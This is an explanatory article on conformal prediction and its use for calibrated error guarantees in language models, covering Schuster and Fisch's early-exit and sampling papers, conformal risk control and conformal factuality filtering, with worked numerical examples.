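# Tal Schuster's conformal prediction work and its influence on reliability guarantees for language models

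## How held-out examples give an error guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses held-out examples to set a threshold on a model's output, so that a chosen error rate holds for new examples, whatever the model. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it starting in the late 1990s. Tal Schuster is one of several people who later applied it to large language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Google Research's *Tal Schuster* profile lists Schuster as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Schuster earned a PhD at MIT under Regina Barzilay and describes "reliable uncertainty estimates for practical applications" as a main line of work.

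Four papers from 2021 to 2023 are at issue, all with several authors:

- Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers* (CATs for short), calibrated when a model may skip its remaining layers. The authors are Tal Schuster, Adam Fisch, Tommi Jaakkola and Regina Barzilay.
- *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022), or CALM, makes the same kind of decision for each token of generated text. Schuster and Fisch wrote it with Jai Gupta, Mostafa Dehghani, Dara Bahri, Vinh Q. Tran, Yi Tay and Donald Metzler.
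- Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the guarantee from right-or-wrong errors to graded losses. The authors are Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates, Fisch, Lihua Lei and Schuster.
- Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrated when to stop sampling answers from a model. The authors are Victor Quach, Fisch, Schuster, Adam Yala, Jae Ho Sohn, Jaakkola and Barzilay.

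Fisch co-wrote all four, so this conformal work is as much Fisch's as Schuster's. Schuster's project page, *Conformal Prediction* (2020), also lists three more papers from 2021 and 2022, all with Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, and a tutorial with Fisch and Robin Jia. One of the three papers introduced the "admission" idea (a test of whether an output counts as acceptable) that *Conformal Language Modeling* relied on. The page lists nothing later than June 2023. The Google Research profile shows 2024 conference versions of the last two papers above, but the other 2024 work listed there is about text with source citations and faster model designs.

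### Split conformal prediction

All four papers build on one short procedure. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a model that reads a clinical report and assigns a probability to each of several diseases. The user wants a short list of diseases that contains the right one with probability at least 1−α, where α is the error level the user will tolerate.

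1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits the report badly. One minus the model's probability for that label is a common choice.
2. Gather n reports with known diagnoses that played no part in training. This is the calibration set. Compute the score of the correct diagnosis in each.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new report, list every disease whose score is at or below the threshold.

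With n = 9 and α = 0.2, the formula gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest of the nine scores. If that score is 0.85, the list for a new report includes every disease the model gives a probability of at least 0.15, which might be one disease or four.

That list contains the right diagnosis 80% of the time if the new report and the nine old ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. When all ten scores are ranked from smallest to largest, the new one, which nobody can compute yet, is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks (ignoring ties). The list misses the right diagnosis only when the new score exceeds the eighth smallest of the other nine, so that it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens two times in ten.

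This proof makes no assumptions about the model. It also makes none about the shape of the data's distribution, which is why statisticians call the guarantee distribution-free. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition than the usual textbook assumption of independent draws from a single source, since such draws are always exchangeable. A very poor model still gets the 80% guarantee, but its lists are longer.

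The "+1" in the formula matters most in small samples. With ten calibration examples, the eighth smallest score would cover only 8/11 of new cases, about 73%, so the formula uses the ninth, which covers about 82%. With three examples, the formula gives the fourth smallest score, which does not exist, so the method lists every disease. For an error level of 1%, the list can exclude diseases only if there are at least 99 calibration examples.

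The guarantee is *marginal*: it holds on average over inputs and over calibration sets. Both averages can hide a good deal.

The guarantee is an average over inputs, so it can hold even when patients with hard cases are badly served. If four fifths of the reports are easy and the list includes the right diagnosis for 95% of them, while the remaining fifth are hard and it does so for 20%, the overall figure is exactly 80%, which satisfies an 80% guarantee. Campos and colleagues note that a guarantee for every individual input is impossible under these assumptions. One can, however, calibrate separately within categories fixed in advance.

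The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine reports that the user might have collected, so the true coverage for the user's own set may be higher or lower. For independent examples with continuous scores, the true coverage falls below some level c exactly when at least eight of the nine scores land in the lowest fraction c of the distribution. A binomial calculation therefore puts the true coverage below 80% for about 44% of calibration sets and below 60% for 7%. Larger sets narrow this spread but do not remove it.

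### Learn then Test

A user who will calibrate once and then deploy may want protection against an unlucky calibration set. *Learn then Test* (2021), by Angelopoulos, Bates, Emmanuel Candès, Michael Jordan and Lihua Lei, provided it. Schuster and Fisch were not coauthors. The paper guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true error rate of the chosen threshold is at most α. δ is the allowed chance that an unlucky calibration set yields a threshold whose true error rate exceeds α.

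The method treats calibration as hypothesis testing. For each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis is that the threshold's true error rate exceeds α. The calibration set yields a p-value, which bounds the probability of seeing as few errors as were observed if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is small enough, the method rejects the hypothesis and certifies the threshold.

Suppose a user tests a single threshold, fixed in advance, on 100 calibration examples, with α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. For losses that are either 0 or 1, Quach and colleagues use the exact binomial p-value, which is the probability that 100 trials with a 20% failure rate produce no more failures than the user saw. This is about 0.047 for 13 failures and about 0.080 for 14, so the user can certify a true failure rate of at most 20% only if they see 13 or fewer failures. The p-value in *Learn then Test* also covers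 losses between 0 and 1, which makes it stricter, and it would allow at most 11 failures in this example.

Usually there are many candidate thresholds, which makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. If 20 bad thresholds each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, a crude remedy, divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each needs a p-value of at most 0.0025, which reduces the number of permitted failures from 13 to 9.

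Fixed sequence testing is often much less conservative. The user orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, typically from most to least cautious, then tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The user needs no correction for multiple testing, because a bad threshold can be certified only if the first bad one passes its test, which has probability at most δ. The user may then compare the certified thresholds on the same calibration data and pick any of them. If no threshold passes, the procedure returns nothing.

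Learn then Test doesn't require the error rate to fall steadily along the sequence, and it allows a threshold to consist of several numbers. *Conformal Language Modeling* builds on it because of this flexibility, since it has three thresholds to set together. But Learn then Test requires independent examples from one distribution, which is a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability.

### Conformal risk control

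Many errors in language output are partial. An answer can be half right, or a summary can omit two facts out of ten. *Conformal Risk Control* replaces the yes-or-no miss with a loss L(λ), which measures how bad the output is when the setting is λ. A larger λ is more cautious. The aim is to use the calibration set to choose λ so that the expected loss on a new example is at most α.

The loss must satisfy two main conditions. It can never exceed some known maximum B, and for each example it can never rise as λ becomes more cautious. (There are technical conditions too: the loss must be continuous from the right, and the most cautious setting must always achieve a loss of at most α.) Write R̂(λ) for the average loss over the n calibration examples. The rule is to take the smallest λ for which

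n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

This amounts to adding one imaginary example with the worst possible loss and requiring the average to stay within α. With n = 99, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the condition is 0.99 · R̂(λ) + 0.01 ≤ 0.1, so the average calibration loss must be at most 0.0909. All 100 losses may add up to at most 10, and the imaginary example counts as 1, so the 99 calibration losses may add up to at most 9.

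The final version of *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) proves the guarantee by comparing the chosen λ with an ideal one, λ′, which could be computed only if the new example's loss were also known. λ′ is the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n+1 examples is at most α. Since the rule substitutes the worst case for the unknown loss, the chosen λ is always at least as cautious as λ′. The loss never rises with caution, so the new example's loss at the chosen λ is no greater than at λ′. λ′ depends only on the collection of n+1 examples, not on their order. By exchangeability, the new example is equally likely to be any one of them, so its expected loss at λ′ is their average loss, which is at most α.

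Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the correct answer's score exceeds λ and 0 otherwise. The number of calibration scores above λ, plus one, can then be at most α(n+1). With nine examples and α = 0.2, at most one score can be above λ, so the smallest allowed λ is the eighth smallest score, as before.

Conformal risk control allows more failures than Learn then Test. On 100 examples with a 0/1 loss and α = 0.2, it permits 19 failures, where the single-threshold test permitted 13. Under mild continuity conditions, its expected loss also stays within 2B/(n+1) of the target, whereas the safety margin of Learn then Test shrinks only at a rate of 1/√n. But the guarantee is weaker, because the expectation again averages over calibration sets. A user who calibrates once and cannot tolerate an unlucky calibration set has reason to accept the stricter limit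 of 13 failures.

Some systems use both methods. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, sets its hallucination threshold by conformal risk control because the threshold is a single number and the loss is monotone in it. For omissions, it has to choose from a two-dimensional grid of settings, so it uses fixed sequence testing.

The language experiment in *Conformal Risk Control* uses Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset. The model retrieves Wikipedia passages, extracts candidate answers from them and scores each one, and λ determines which candidates go into the returned set. The loss is one minus the best F1 score between any returned candidate and any reference answer. F1 measures word overlap by combining precision and recall. When asked who told the story of the prodigal son, the system returned a set that included "jesus", "robert wilkins", "david" and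 "keith green". The reference answer was "Jesus Christ", so the best F1 was 0.66 and the loss was about a third. Adding candidates cannot lower the best F1 score, so the loss is monotone.

The experiment used 2,500 questions for calibration and the other 1,110 for testing, repeated over 1,000 random splits with α = 0.3. The mean loss was 0.2996, just under the target, with a standard deviation of 0.0150, so many individual splits came out above 0.3. The guarantee allows this because it covers only the average. The results are good evidence that the guarantee holds on real language data, but weaker evidence that the method is useful. Each set is scored only on its best answer, however many wrong answers it contains, and the model copies short spans where a modern chatbot would write free text.

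### Losses that rise, and losses in the tail

The monotonicity condition rules out some losses that people care about. Suppose a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and we want to limit the share of its answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold can remove right answers as well as wrong ones, so that share can go up. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that for losses of this kind the rule can fail, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B.

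Monotonicity lets the search run from bold to cautious settings and stop at the first one that passes, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out. Without it, every extra setting is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck, which is also why Learn then Test needs corrections. For example, with n = 99 and α = 0.1 as before, the search might try a thousand settings that each fail 20% of the time, independently of one another, before it reaches a perfectly safe one. A setting passes if it shows nine failures or fewer, which each bad setting does about once in 370 calibration sets. The chance that at least one of the thousand passes is 93%, and the rule stops at the first that does. The expected loss is therefore about 0.19, nearly twice the 0.1 the user allowed.

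The 2022 paper already included one fix, which replaces each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but the result is very conservative unless the loss was already nearly monotone. Two papers from 2026 do better. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) keeps the original rule and bounds how far the expected loss can exceed α. For a grid of m settings and n independent examples, the excess is at most of order √(log m / n), provided that the last setting's true average loss is within α, and no better order is possible for this rule. With 100 settings and B = 1, the bound is 0.056 at n = 1,000 and 0.018 at n = 10,000. A user can subtract it from the target in advance, but at α = 0.1 with a thousand examples that means aiming for 0.044. Aldirawi, Li and Guo consider the excess modest at realistic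 sample sizes, which is fair for tens of thousands of examples but rather optimistic for a thousand.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, took a different route, through stability: how much the average loss can change when one example leaves the calibration set. For a system that may abstain, the accuracy of the answers it does give is at least

1 − α − 2·max(α, 1−α)·E[K]/(n+1),

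where K is the largest number of places in the confidence ranking by which removing one example can move the threshold. If α = 0.1, n = 999 and K averages 5, the penalty is under one percentage point. A model whose confidence ranks its answers sensibly should have a small K. But the user has to estimate E[K] by resampling the data, so in practice the guarantee is only as good as that estimate. The paper's applications are images and recidivism predictions; none is a language task.

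Expected loss also reveals little about how bad the worst cases are. An average loss of 0.1 could mean that every answer is slightly off, or that nine in ten are perfect and the other is worthless. *Conformal Risk Control* could already bound a quantile of the loss, but it left open whether the approach extends to the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over, say, the worst 10% of cases. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Conformal Risk Training* that it does. For the worst 10%, the CVaR of a loss L is the minimum over t of t + 10·E[max(L−t, 0)], so any fixed t gives an upper bound. They choose t on separate data and apply the conformal risk control rule to the transformed loss t + 10·max(L−t, 0), which is still monotone because L is. The guarantee still requires exchangeability. They also built a training method on this result and tested it on tumour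 images and battery storage.

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) extends tail control to online settings where the data may change over time or come from an adversary. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) addresses tail risk in language models and cites both *Conformal Risk Control* and *Conformal Language Modeling*.

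## Calibrated rules for when to stop computing or sampling

Three of the four papers use these guarantees to decide when a language model can stop working on an input, either after some of its layers or after a few sampled answers. In each case, a score estimates whether stopping is safe, and calibration turns the score into a stopping rule with a chosen error rate.

### Skipping layers in a classifier

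A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, passes its input through a stack of layers and normally makes a prediction only after the last one. Easy inputs often need fewer layers. CATs, the 2021 system, adds a small classifier after each intermediate layer to make a provisional prediction, so the model can exit early by using that prediction and skipping the remaining layers. A second small classifier at each layer produces an agreement score, which estimates whether the provisional prediction will match the full model's. It uses the layer's internal representation, the predictions so far, and the gap in probability between the top two labels. The system exits at the first layer where the agreement score exceeds a threshold, and runs all the layers if none does.

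The error here is disagreement, so α is the share of inputs on which the early prediction may differ from the full model's. Schuster and colleagues set the threshold in three steps:

1. Run the full model and all the early classifiers on every calibration input.
2. For each input, find the layers that disagreed with the final prediction, and record the highest agreement score that any of them received. Leave out inputs on which every layer agreed.
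3. Add one infinite score to the list, for the unseen input, and use the (1−α) quantile as the threshold for every layer.

Suppose layers 3, 5 and 9 disagree with the final prediction on some input and have scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. The input contributes the largest score, 0.7, because a threshold at least that high would have prevented an exit at any of the three layers. With 99 such scores, one per input, and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest. The ranking argument behind split conformal prediction then applies unchanged.

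Because only the maximum is recorded, all the layers can share one threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each of the 23 intermediate layers of a 24-layer model, with a Bonferroni correction, is much more cautious. Schuster and colleagues compared the two methods on IMDB, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, using the 24-layer model Albert. At α = 0.05, the model used 15.69 layers on average with separate thresholds and 10.83 with the shared threshold.

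With the shared threshold, predictions matched the full model's on 97.15% of reviews, more than the required 95%. The procedure is conservative for two reasons. The calibration ignores inputs on which every layer agrees, even though these can never cause an error. Also, an overconfident wrong layer does no harm if the system has already exited at an earlier layer that was right.

The savings vary a lot by task. At the same α, sorting news articles by topic took 10.17 layers on average, but checking claims against Wikipedia took 16.79. At α = 0.1, a simple implementation ran about 1.8 times as fast as the full model on IMDB but saved less than 3% of the time on a sentence-similarity task.

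These methods guarantee only agreement with the full model, so a faster version of an inaccurate classifier could meet the guarantee just as easily. CATs needs no labels for calibration because the full model's predictions serve as the reference. If the two disagree on at most 5% of inputs, accuracy can fall by at most five percentage points. On IMDB, it fell from 94.0% to 92.7%.

### Skipping layers in generated text

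Early exiting is harder with generated text, because each token depends on the ones before it and a bad early exit can harm the rest of the answer. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* lets each token exit at its own layer, but sets the exit threshold based on the quality of the finished text.

Exiting early also creates an engineering problem, because later tokens need internal states from layers that earlier tokens skipped. CALM copies the state from the exit layer to the layers above it. To measure the harm from copying, Schuster, Fisch and their coauthors tried a perfect exit signal, which made the model stop at the first layer whose top token matched the last layer's. An eight-layer T5 model then used only 1.53 layers per token when summarizing news. Its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 38.32 to 38.24, so copying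 did almost no damage in this small model.

The user can choose between two limits on the finished text:

- *Textual consistency* means that the average dissimilarity between the early-exit text and the full model's text is at most α. Like CATs, it needs no labels.
- *Risk consistency* means that the early-exit text does at most α worse than the full model's text, on average, when both are scored against human-written references. This needs the references.

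Suppose the full model's summary of an article scores 0.40 against the reference, the early-exit summary scores 0.38, and the two summaries have a similarity of 0.60. The article then adds 0.40 to the average for textual consistency and 0.02 to the average for risk consistency. Two summaries can be about equally good and still share few words, so risk consistency usually permits earlier exits. Its guarantee is still relative to the full model, so if that model writes poor summaries, the early-exit summaries may be worse by up to α on average.

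A stricter threshold does not always produce better text, so CALM uses Learn then Test, with fixed sequence testing from the strictest threshold down. If none passes, every token goes through the full model. The number of calibration prompts matters a good deal. Under the simplest valid test the paper gives, with α = 0.05 and a failure probability δ of 0.05, a threshold passes on 1,000 prompts only if the measured loss is at most 0.011. On 10,000 prompts the limit rises to 0.038. (The experiments use a sharper test.)

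The best-known result comes from news summarization with the eight-layer T5. With risk consistency at α = 0.05, the model used 1.73 layers per token and ran an estimated 3.53 times as fast. This is less impressive given that a tolerance of 0.05 is five ROUGE-L points, about an eighth of the full model's score of 38, and that total arithmetic in the decoder, the part of the model that writes the text, roughly doubled. The arithmetic increased because checking confidence at each layer means computing a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and the speedup relies on hardware doing those checks in parallel with the next layer. Measuring confidence with a small trained classifier instead did reduce the arithmetic, with an estimated speedup of 2.09 times. Under textual consistency with α = 0.1, the model used 5.73 layers per token with the vocabulary-based measure, and the speedup was only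 1.41 times.

### What later early-exit work kept

Bae, Ko and colleagues (2023) tested CALM on larger models in *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models*. With T5-large and a requirement to keep 99% of the full model's score, CALM was slower than the full model on two summarization datasets, at 0.72 and 0.86 times its speed. On two more datasets with longer texts and another model, the figures were 0.85 and 0.65. CALM was about twice as fast as the full model on short question answering. These results don't contradict the original speedup, because the tolerance was much tighter than five points out of 38, but they show how much that speedup depended on a small model and a generous α. Copying states also reduced quality more in the larger models. Even with a perfect exit signal, it lowered T5-large's score by a full ROUGE-L point on news summaries, and the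 model for long texts lost eight points on one dataset.

Their replacement, FREE, has only two exits, one after a fixed number of early layers and one at the end. Tokens that exit early wait in a queue. When a harder token needs the full model, the queued tokens go through the remaining layers alongside it, so nothing has to be copied. This also shows, without extra computation, whether the full model would have chosen the same tokens.

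FREE uses those comparisons to set its threshold. It fits one Beta distribution (a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1) to the confidence scores of tokens on which the two exits agreed, and another to the scores of tokens on which they disagreed. The threshold is the lowest confidence at which the fitted curves give a probability of agreement of at least 0.4. This calculation makes the artificial assumption that agreement and disagreement are equally common. The first 3% of the examples are enough to fit the curves.

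This does not preserve the guarantee. The threshold depends on how well the curves fit, the value 0.4 is set by hand, and Bae and colleagues state no bound on the error. FREE kept at least 99% of the full model's score on four of six datasets, but it kept 98.6% on a collection of multi-document news summaries, and in translation the score fell from 39.39 to 38.17, a loss of 3%. FREE does avoid a separate calibration run, which Bae and colleagues regard as an obstacle to deployment. Their objection has some merit, although calibrating for textual consistency needs only unlabelled prompts and computing time.

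Bae's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*, raises another practical difficulty. Servers process many requests in batches, and letting tokens exit at different depths can slow the whole batch. The later chapters turn to models that pass tokens through the same layers repeatedly, with a small router that learns during pretraining how many passes each token should get. This group's work, at least, kept CALM's per-token decision but not its calibrated threshold.

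Calibration is now also applied to reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer and use much of their computation on that chain. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) cite three papers from 2025 and 2026 that calibrate when such a model may stop reasoning, or when to reject an AI agent's attempt at a task. They say this work builds on fixed sequence testing, as CALM does, and on e-values, which are test statistics suited to repeated checks while a process is running. As with CALM, the designer of such a rule can calibrate without labels against the answer the model would have reached with its full reasoning, or against the correct answer, which requires labels.

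### Sampling until one answer is acceptable

Quach and colleagues applied the same idea to sampling. An open-ended question has no finite list of labels, so split conformal prediction cannot test every possible answer. Their procedure instead builds a set of answers one sample at a time. The set should contain at least one acceptable answer with probability at least 1−α, where an admission function (a human judgement or an automatic test) determines what is acceptable.

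For each question the procedure runs a loop:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is too low. In the experiments this score is the model's own probability for the answer, adjusted for length.
3. Discard it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set.
4. Otherwise add it, and stop if the confidence score of the whole set is high enough.
5. If not, return to step 1, until the sampling budget runs out.

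The stopping rule has to draw enough samples that the chance of all of them failing is at most α. Suppose α = 0.1 and each sample independently has a 0.3 chance of being acceptable. The chance that k samples all fail is 0.7^k, which is 0.118 for six samples and 0.082 for seven, so seven are needed.

Real questions differ in difficulty, which changes the number of samples needed. If half the questions have a success chance of 0.5 and the other half 0.1, the average is still 0.3, but seven samples now fail 24% of the time. A fixed number of samples would have to be 16, and most of those drawn for easy questions would be unnecessary. A good confidence score lets the procedure stop early on easy questions and continue on hard ones.

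Quach and colleagues use part of the calibration data to find promising combinations of thresholds for quality, similarity and stopping. They then certify some of these combinations by fixed sequence testing on the rest of the data. From the certified combinations, the procedure picks the one that best balances keeping sets small with drawing few samples after an acceptable answer has turned up. Unlike calibrating CATs, this procedure requires references or human judges to determine whether sampled answers are acceptable.

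Quach and colleagues tried three tasks, with a cap of 20 samples per question:

| Task | Model | An output is acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | An image encoder with a small GPT-2 | An automatic labeller finds the same 14 labels in it as in the radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL | Its ROUGE-L score against a human summary is at least 0.35 (on a scale of 0 to 1) |
| Trivia questions | LLaMA-13B | It exactly matches a reference answer, apart from articles, capitals and punctuation |

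Over 100 trials per setting, the average failure rate never exceeded the target. Efficiency gains varied more by task. The baseline drew the same number of samples for every question and kept them all. On trivia questions, rules that used the model's probabilities produced sets less than half as large as the baseline's, averaged over error levels. On the two tasks with longer outputs, the baseline's sets were comparable in size. A version of the baseline that discarded duplicates produced sets about as small as those from the more elaborate rules, which suggests that much of the reduction came from removing repeated answers. The probabilities helped more with deciding when to stop, and the rule based only on the best answer in the set generally wasted the fewest samples.

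These models are old and mostly small, so the set sizes are a poor guide to current models, which answer far more trivia questions correctly on the first attempt. The form of the guarantee is still relevant, but it ensures only that one of the answers is acceptable, without identifying which.

### Questions for which no sample is acceptable

If all 20 samples are wrong, no choice of thresholds can help. The procedure of Quach and colleagues deals with this indirectly. When 20 samples cannot achieve an error rate as low as α, no combination of thresholds passes its test and the procedure returns nothing. Two papers from 2026, which share some authors, measure the problem directly.

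Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate the lowest achievable error level, or floor. They count the calibration questions for which no sample was acceptable and divide by n+1. With 2,000 calibration questions and 240 such failures, the floor is 12.0%. For any target error level α above the floor, they set a single confidence threshold using the conformal risk control rule. Strictly, that rule requires adding one failure to the count for the unseen question, but this makes no practical difference here. In tests on six datasets with five models, the sets typically missed targets below the floor and met targets above it. Drawing more samples lowered the floor, with diminishing returns.

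Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, distinguish failures where no sampled answer was acceptable from failures where one was but the filter discarded it. The total failure rate is the rate of the first plus the rate of the second among the remaining questions. They tested Llama models on trivia questions, using an automatic check of whether two answers imply each other to decide what was acceptable. Sampling failed on 17.8% of questions with five samples and 10.7% with twenty for the 8-billion-parameter model, and on 6.9% and 4.5% for the 70-billion-parameter model. If the filter may lose an acceptable answer 10% of the time, the smaller model's total failure rate with twenty samples can reach about 20%, twice what a user who saw only the filter's limit would expect.

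Some earlier methods calibrated the filter after dropping the questions on which sampling failed. MiRD keeps them by scoring the reference answer instead, which is available for every calibration question. This requires assuming that the reference scores from all calibration questions are exchangeable with the score of an acceptable sampled answer on a new question where sampling succeeded. Exchangeability of the questions doesn't imply this. Hu and colleagues argue that using reference scores is conservative. Their uncertainty score is one minus the share of samples that agree with an answer, so a reference answer that matches no sample gets the maximum score of 1, and including it can only raise the threshold. A higher threshold can make the prediction sets larger, and once more than α of the calibration questions have such a reference answer, the threshold reaches 1 and the filter keeps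 everything.

Neither method can identify which new questions are hopeless. Emmenegger and colleagues' method returns either one answer or an abstention, instead of a set. A separate model rates how likely each claim in an answer is to be correct, given the claims before it, and the answer's score is the product of these ratings. For a new question, the system generates 20 answers, removes those that score below a minimum set by calibration, and picks at random from the rest. The random pick always includes an "I don't know" response, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for the original 20 answers together. The system therefore abstains 10% of the time if all 20 answers remain, 53% of the time if only two remain, and always if none remain.

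The loss is not monotone, since raising the minimum score can remove a good answer before a bad one. Emmenegger and colleagues apply the worst-loss fix from the 2022 version of *Conformal Risk Control*, which adds little slack here. The guarantee limits the expected loss from false claims to α, where an abstention counts as no loss. It holds exactly for this procedure, which draws a fixed number of answers, but only in the limit of many draws for sampling from the model's full distribution above the minimum score.

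They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to compare posterior sampling with a filter that deletes doubtful claims from a finished answer. Both met their error targets. On mathematics problems, the filter often removed a step that the solution needed, and at factuality targets of 60% and above it left a very large share of solutions incomplete. Posterior sampling kept more solutions whole because it accepts or rejects each answer in one piece. On biographies, the filter scored better once abstentions were counted, because the model that judged the answers rated a heavily cut biography above a refusal. The biographies that posterior sampling did return were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim. Posterior sampling can only choose among answers that the model produces, and there may be no good answer among them when the model has little information about a person.

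## Filtering false claims and declining to answer

A set of 20 answers that includes a good one is awkward to use. Most people want a single answer they can trust, or an "I don't know". Conformal methods can provide either, by deleting the doubtful parts of an answer or withholding it when confidence is low.

### Keeping only the confident sentences

*Conformal Language Modeling* already included a method for filtering answers, which Quach and colleagues call component selection. It splits every answer in the set into sentences, gives each sentence a confidence score and keeps those that reach a threshold. A separate admission function determines whether a single sentence is acceptable. In the experiments, it accepted a sentence if its ROUGE-L score against at least one sentence of the human reference was 0.4 or higher.

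Learn then Test sets the threshold so that, with probability at least 1−δ, the chance that every kept sentence is acceptable is at least 1−α. A single bad sentence counts as a failure. Among the certified thresholds, the method picks the one that keeps the most sentences. Calibration filters all 20 samples for each prompt, even though the sampling procedure often stops sooner. Stopping sooner cannot add bad sentences, so the sentence threshold remains valid under any stopping rule, but it is more cautious than necessary.

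On X-ray reports and news summaries, a trained classifier gave better scores than the language model's own probabilities. A sentence's probability depends on the text before it, so a correct sentence that follows a mistake may get a low probability.

In the published examples, the filter kept little. For one chest X-ray, it kept "AP and lateral views of the chest", which only describes how the image was taken, and a statement that the outline of the heart was normal. It left out a finding of scarring that the model had placed in the wrong lung. For a harder X-ray, it kept nothing. These examples used α = 0.7, so up to 70% of reports could still contain an unacceptable sentence.

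### Conformal factuality

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) built a method around filtering. They define an answer as correct if a reference entails it, meaning that the answer must be true if the reference is. The reference can be a known correct answer or a body of knowledge such as Wikipedia.

This definition turns a single answer into a prediction set. The answer "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" stands for the set of all statements that entail it, including the full truth, "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". A vaguer answer stands for a larger set. An answer is correct exactly when its set contains the reference, which is the kind of guarantee conformal prediction provides. The method never needs to list the set's members. An answer that makes no claims is always correct, so the method can always fall back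 on it.

In practice, the method makes an answer vaguer by deleting sub-claims:

1. GPT-4 answers the question and then splits its answer into sub-claims.
2. Each sub-claim gets a score. The most successful score came from sampling five more answers and having GPT-4 check how far they supported the sub-claim.
3. For each calibration answer, a person labels the sub-claims as true or false. The answer's calibration score is the lowest threshold that would have removed every false one.
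4. The threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these calibration scores, as in split conformal prediction.
5. For a new answer, the method deletes the sub-claims that do not clear the threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into prose.

Suppose one calibration answer, about Marie Curie, contains these five sub-claims (the scores are invented):

| Sub-claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.95 | Yes |
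| She co-discovered polonium | 0.90 | Yes |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911 | 0.70 | No, in 1903 |
| She married Pierre Curie in 1895 | 0.60 | Yes |
| She had three daughters | 0.30 | No, two |

If the filter deletes every claim scored at or below the threshold, 0.70 is the lowest threshold that removes both false claims, though it also removes the true claim about the marriage. This answer therefore contributes 0.70 to the calibration.

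Suppose nine calibration answers have scores of 0, 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.85, where each score is that of the answer's highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if it has none. With α = 0.2, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.70. If a new answer's sub-claims score 0.92, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.40, the filter keeps the first three. It has failed if the claim at 0.74 is false, and it has removed correct information if the last two are true. On average, at least 80% of new answers are guaranteed to have no false claims left after filtering.

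The proof applies the usual ranking argument to the calibration scores. It also depends on the assumption that merging the sub-claims neither adds nor drops content. Under that assumption, annotators can label each sub-claim once instead of checking every possible shortened answer. The assumption could fail because GPT-4 does the merging, so Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the sub-claims next to the merged text.

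They tested the method on biographies from FActScore (a benchmark that checks the individual facts in a text), Google search queries from Natural Questions, and word problems from MATH. They checked GPT-4's claims themselves for the first 50 inputs from each, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They counted subjective claims as correct and unverifiable ones as incorrect.

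| Dataset | Answers with no false claim, before | After filtering | Sub-claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25–30% | About 80% | About half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | About a quarter |
| MATH | About 75% | About 90% | About a tenth |

The biographies improved the most but also lost the most claims. At the 80% target, most of them lost around half their claims, so the filter was removing claims from easy biographies as well as hard ones. Relaxing the goal to allow a set share of the remaining claims to be false saved few additional claims.

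Over 1,000 random splits into halves, average factuality stayed close to the target, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points between splits. Some spread is unavoidable with 25 answers for calibration and 25 for testing. The experiment is good evidence that the filter meets the theorem's guarantee. The removal rates are much less reliable because they are based on 50 answers per dataset, from the version of GPT-4 available in the winter of 2023–24.

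### What conformal factuality owes to the earlier papers

Component selection and conformal factuality both limit how often a false statement survives the filter. Component selection also protects against an unlucky calibration set, which requires a stricter threshold. To judge truth in component selection, Quach and colleagues compared wording with a human reference, so a true finding that the radiologist didn't mention would fail. For conformal factuality, Mohri and Hashimoto checked the facts. Their method outputs one continuous text, whereas component selection highlights sentences from several samples.

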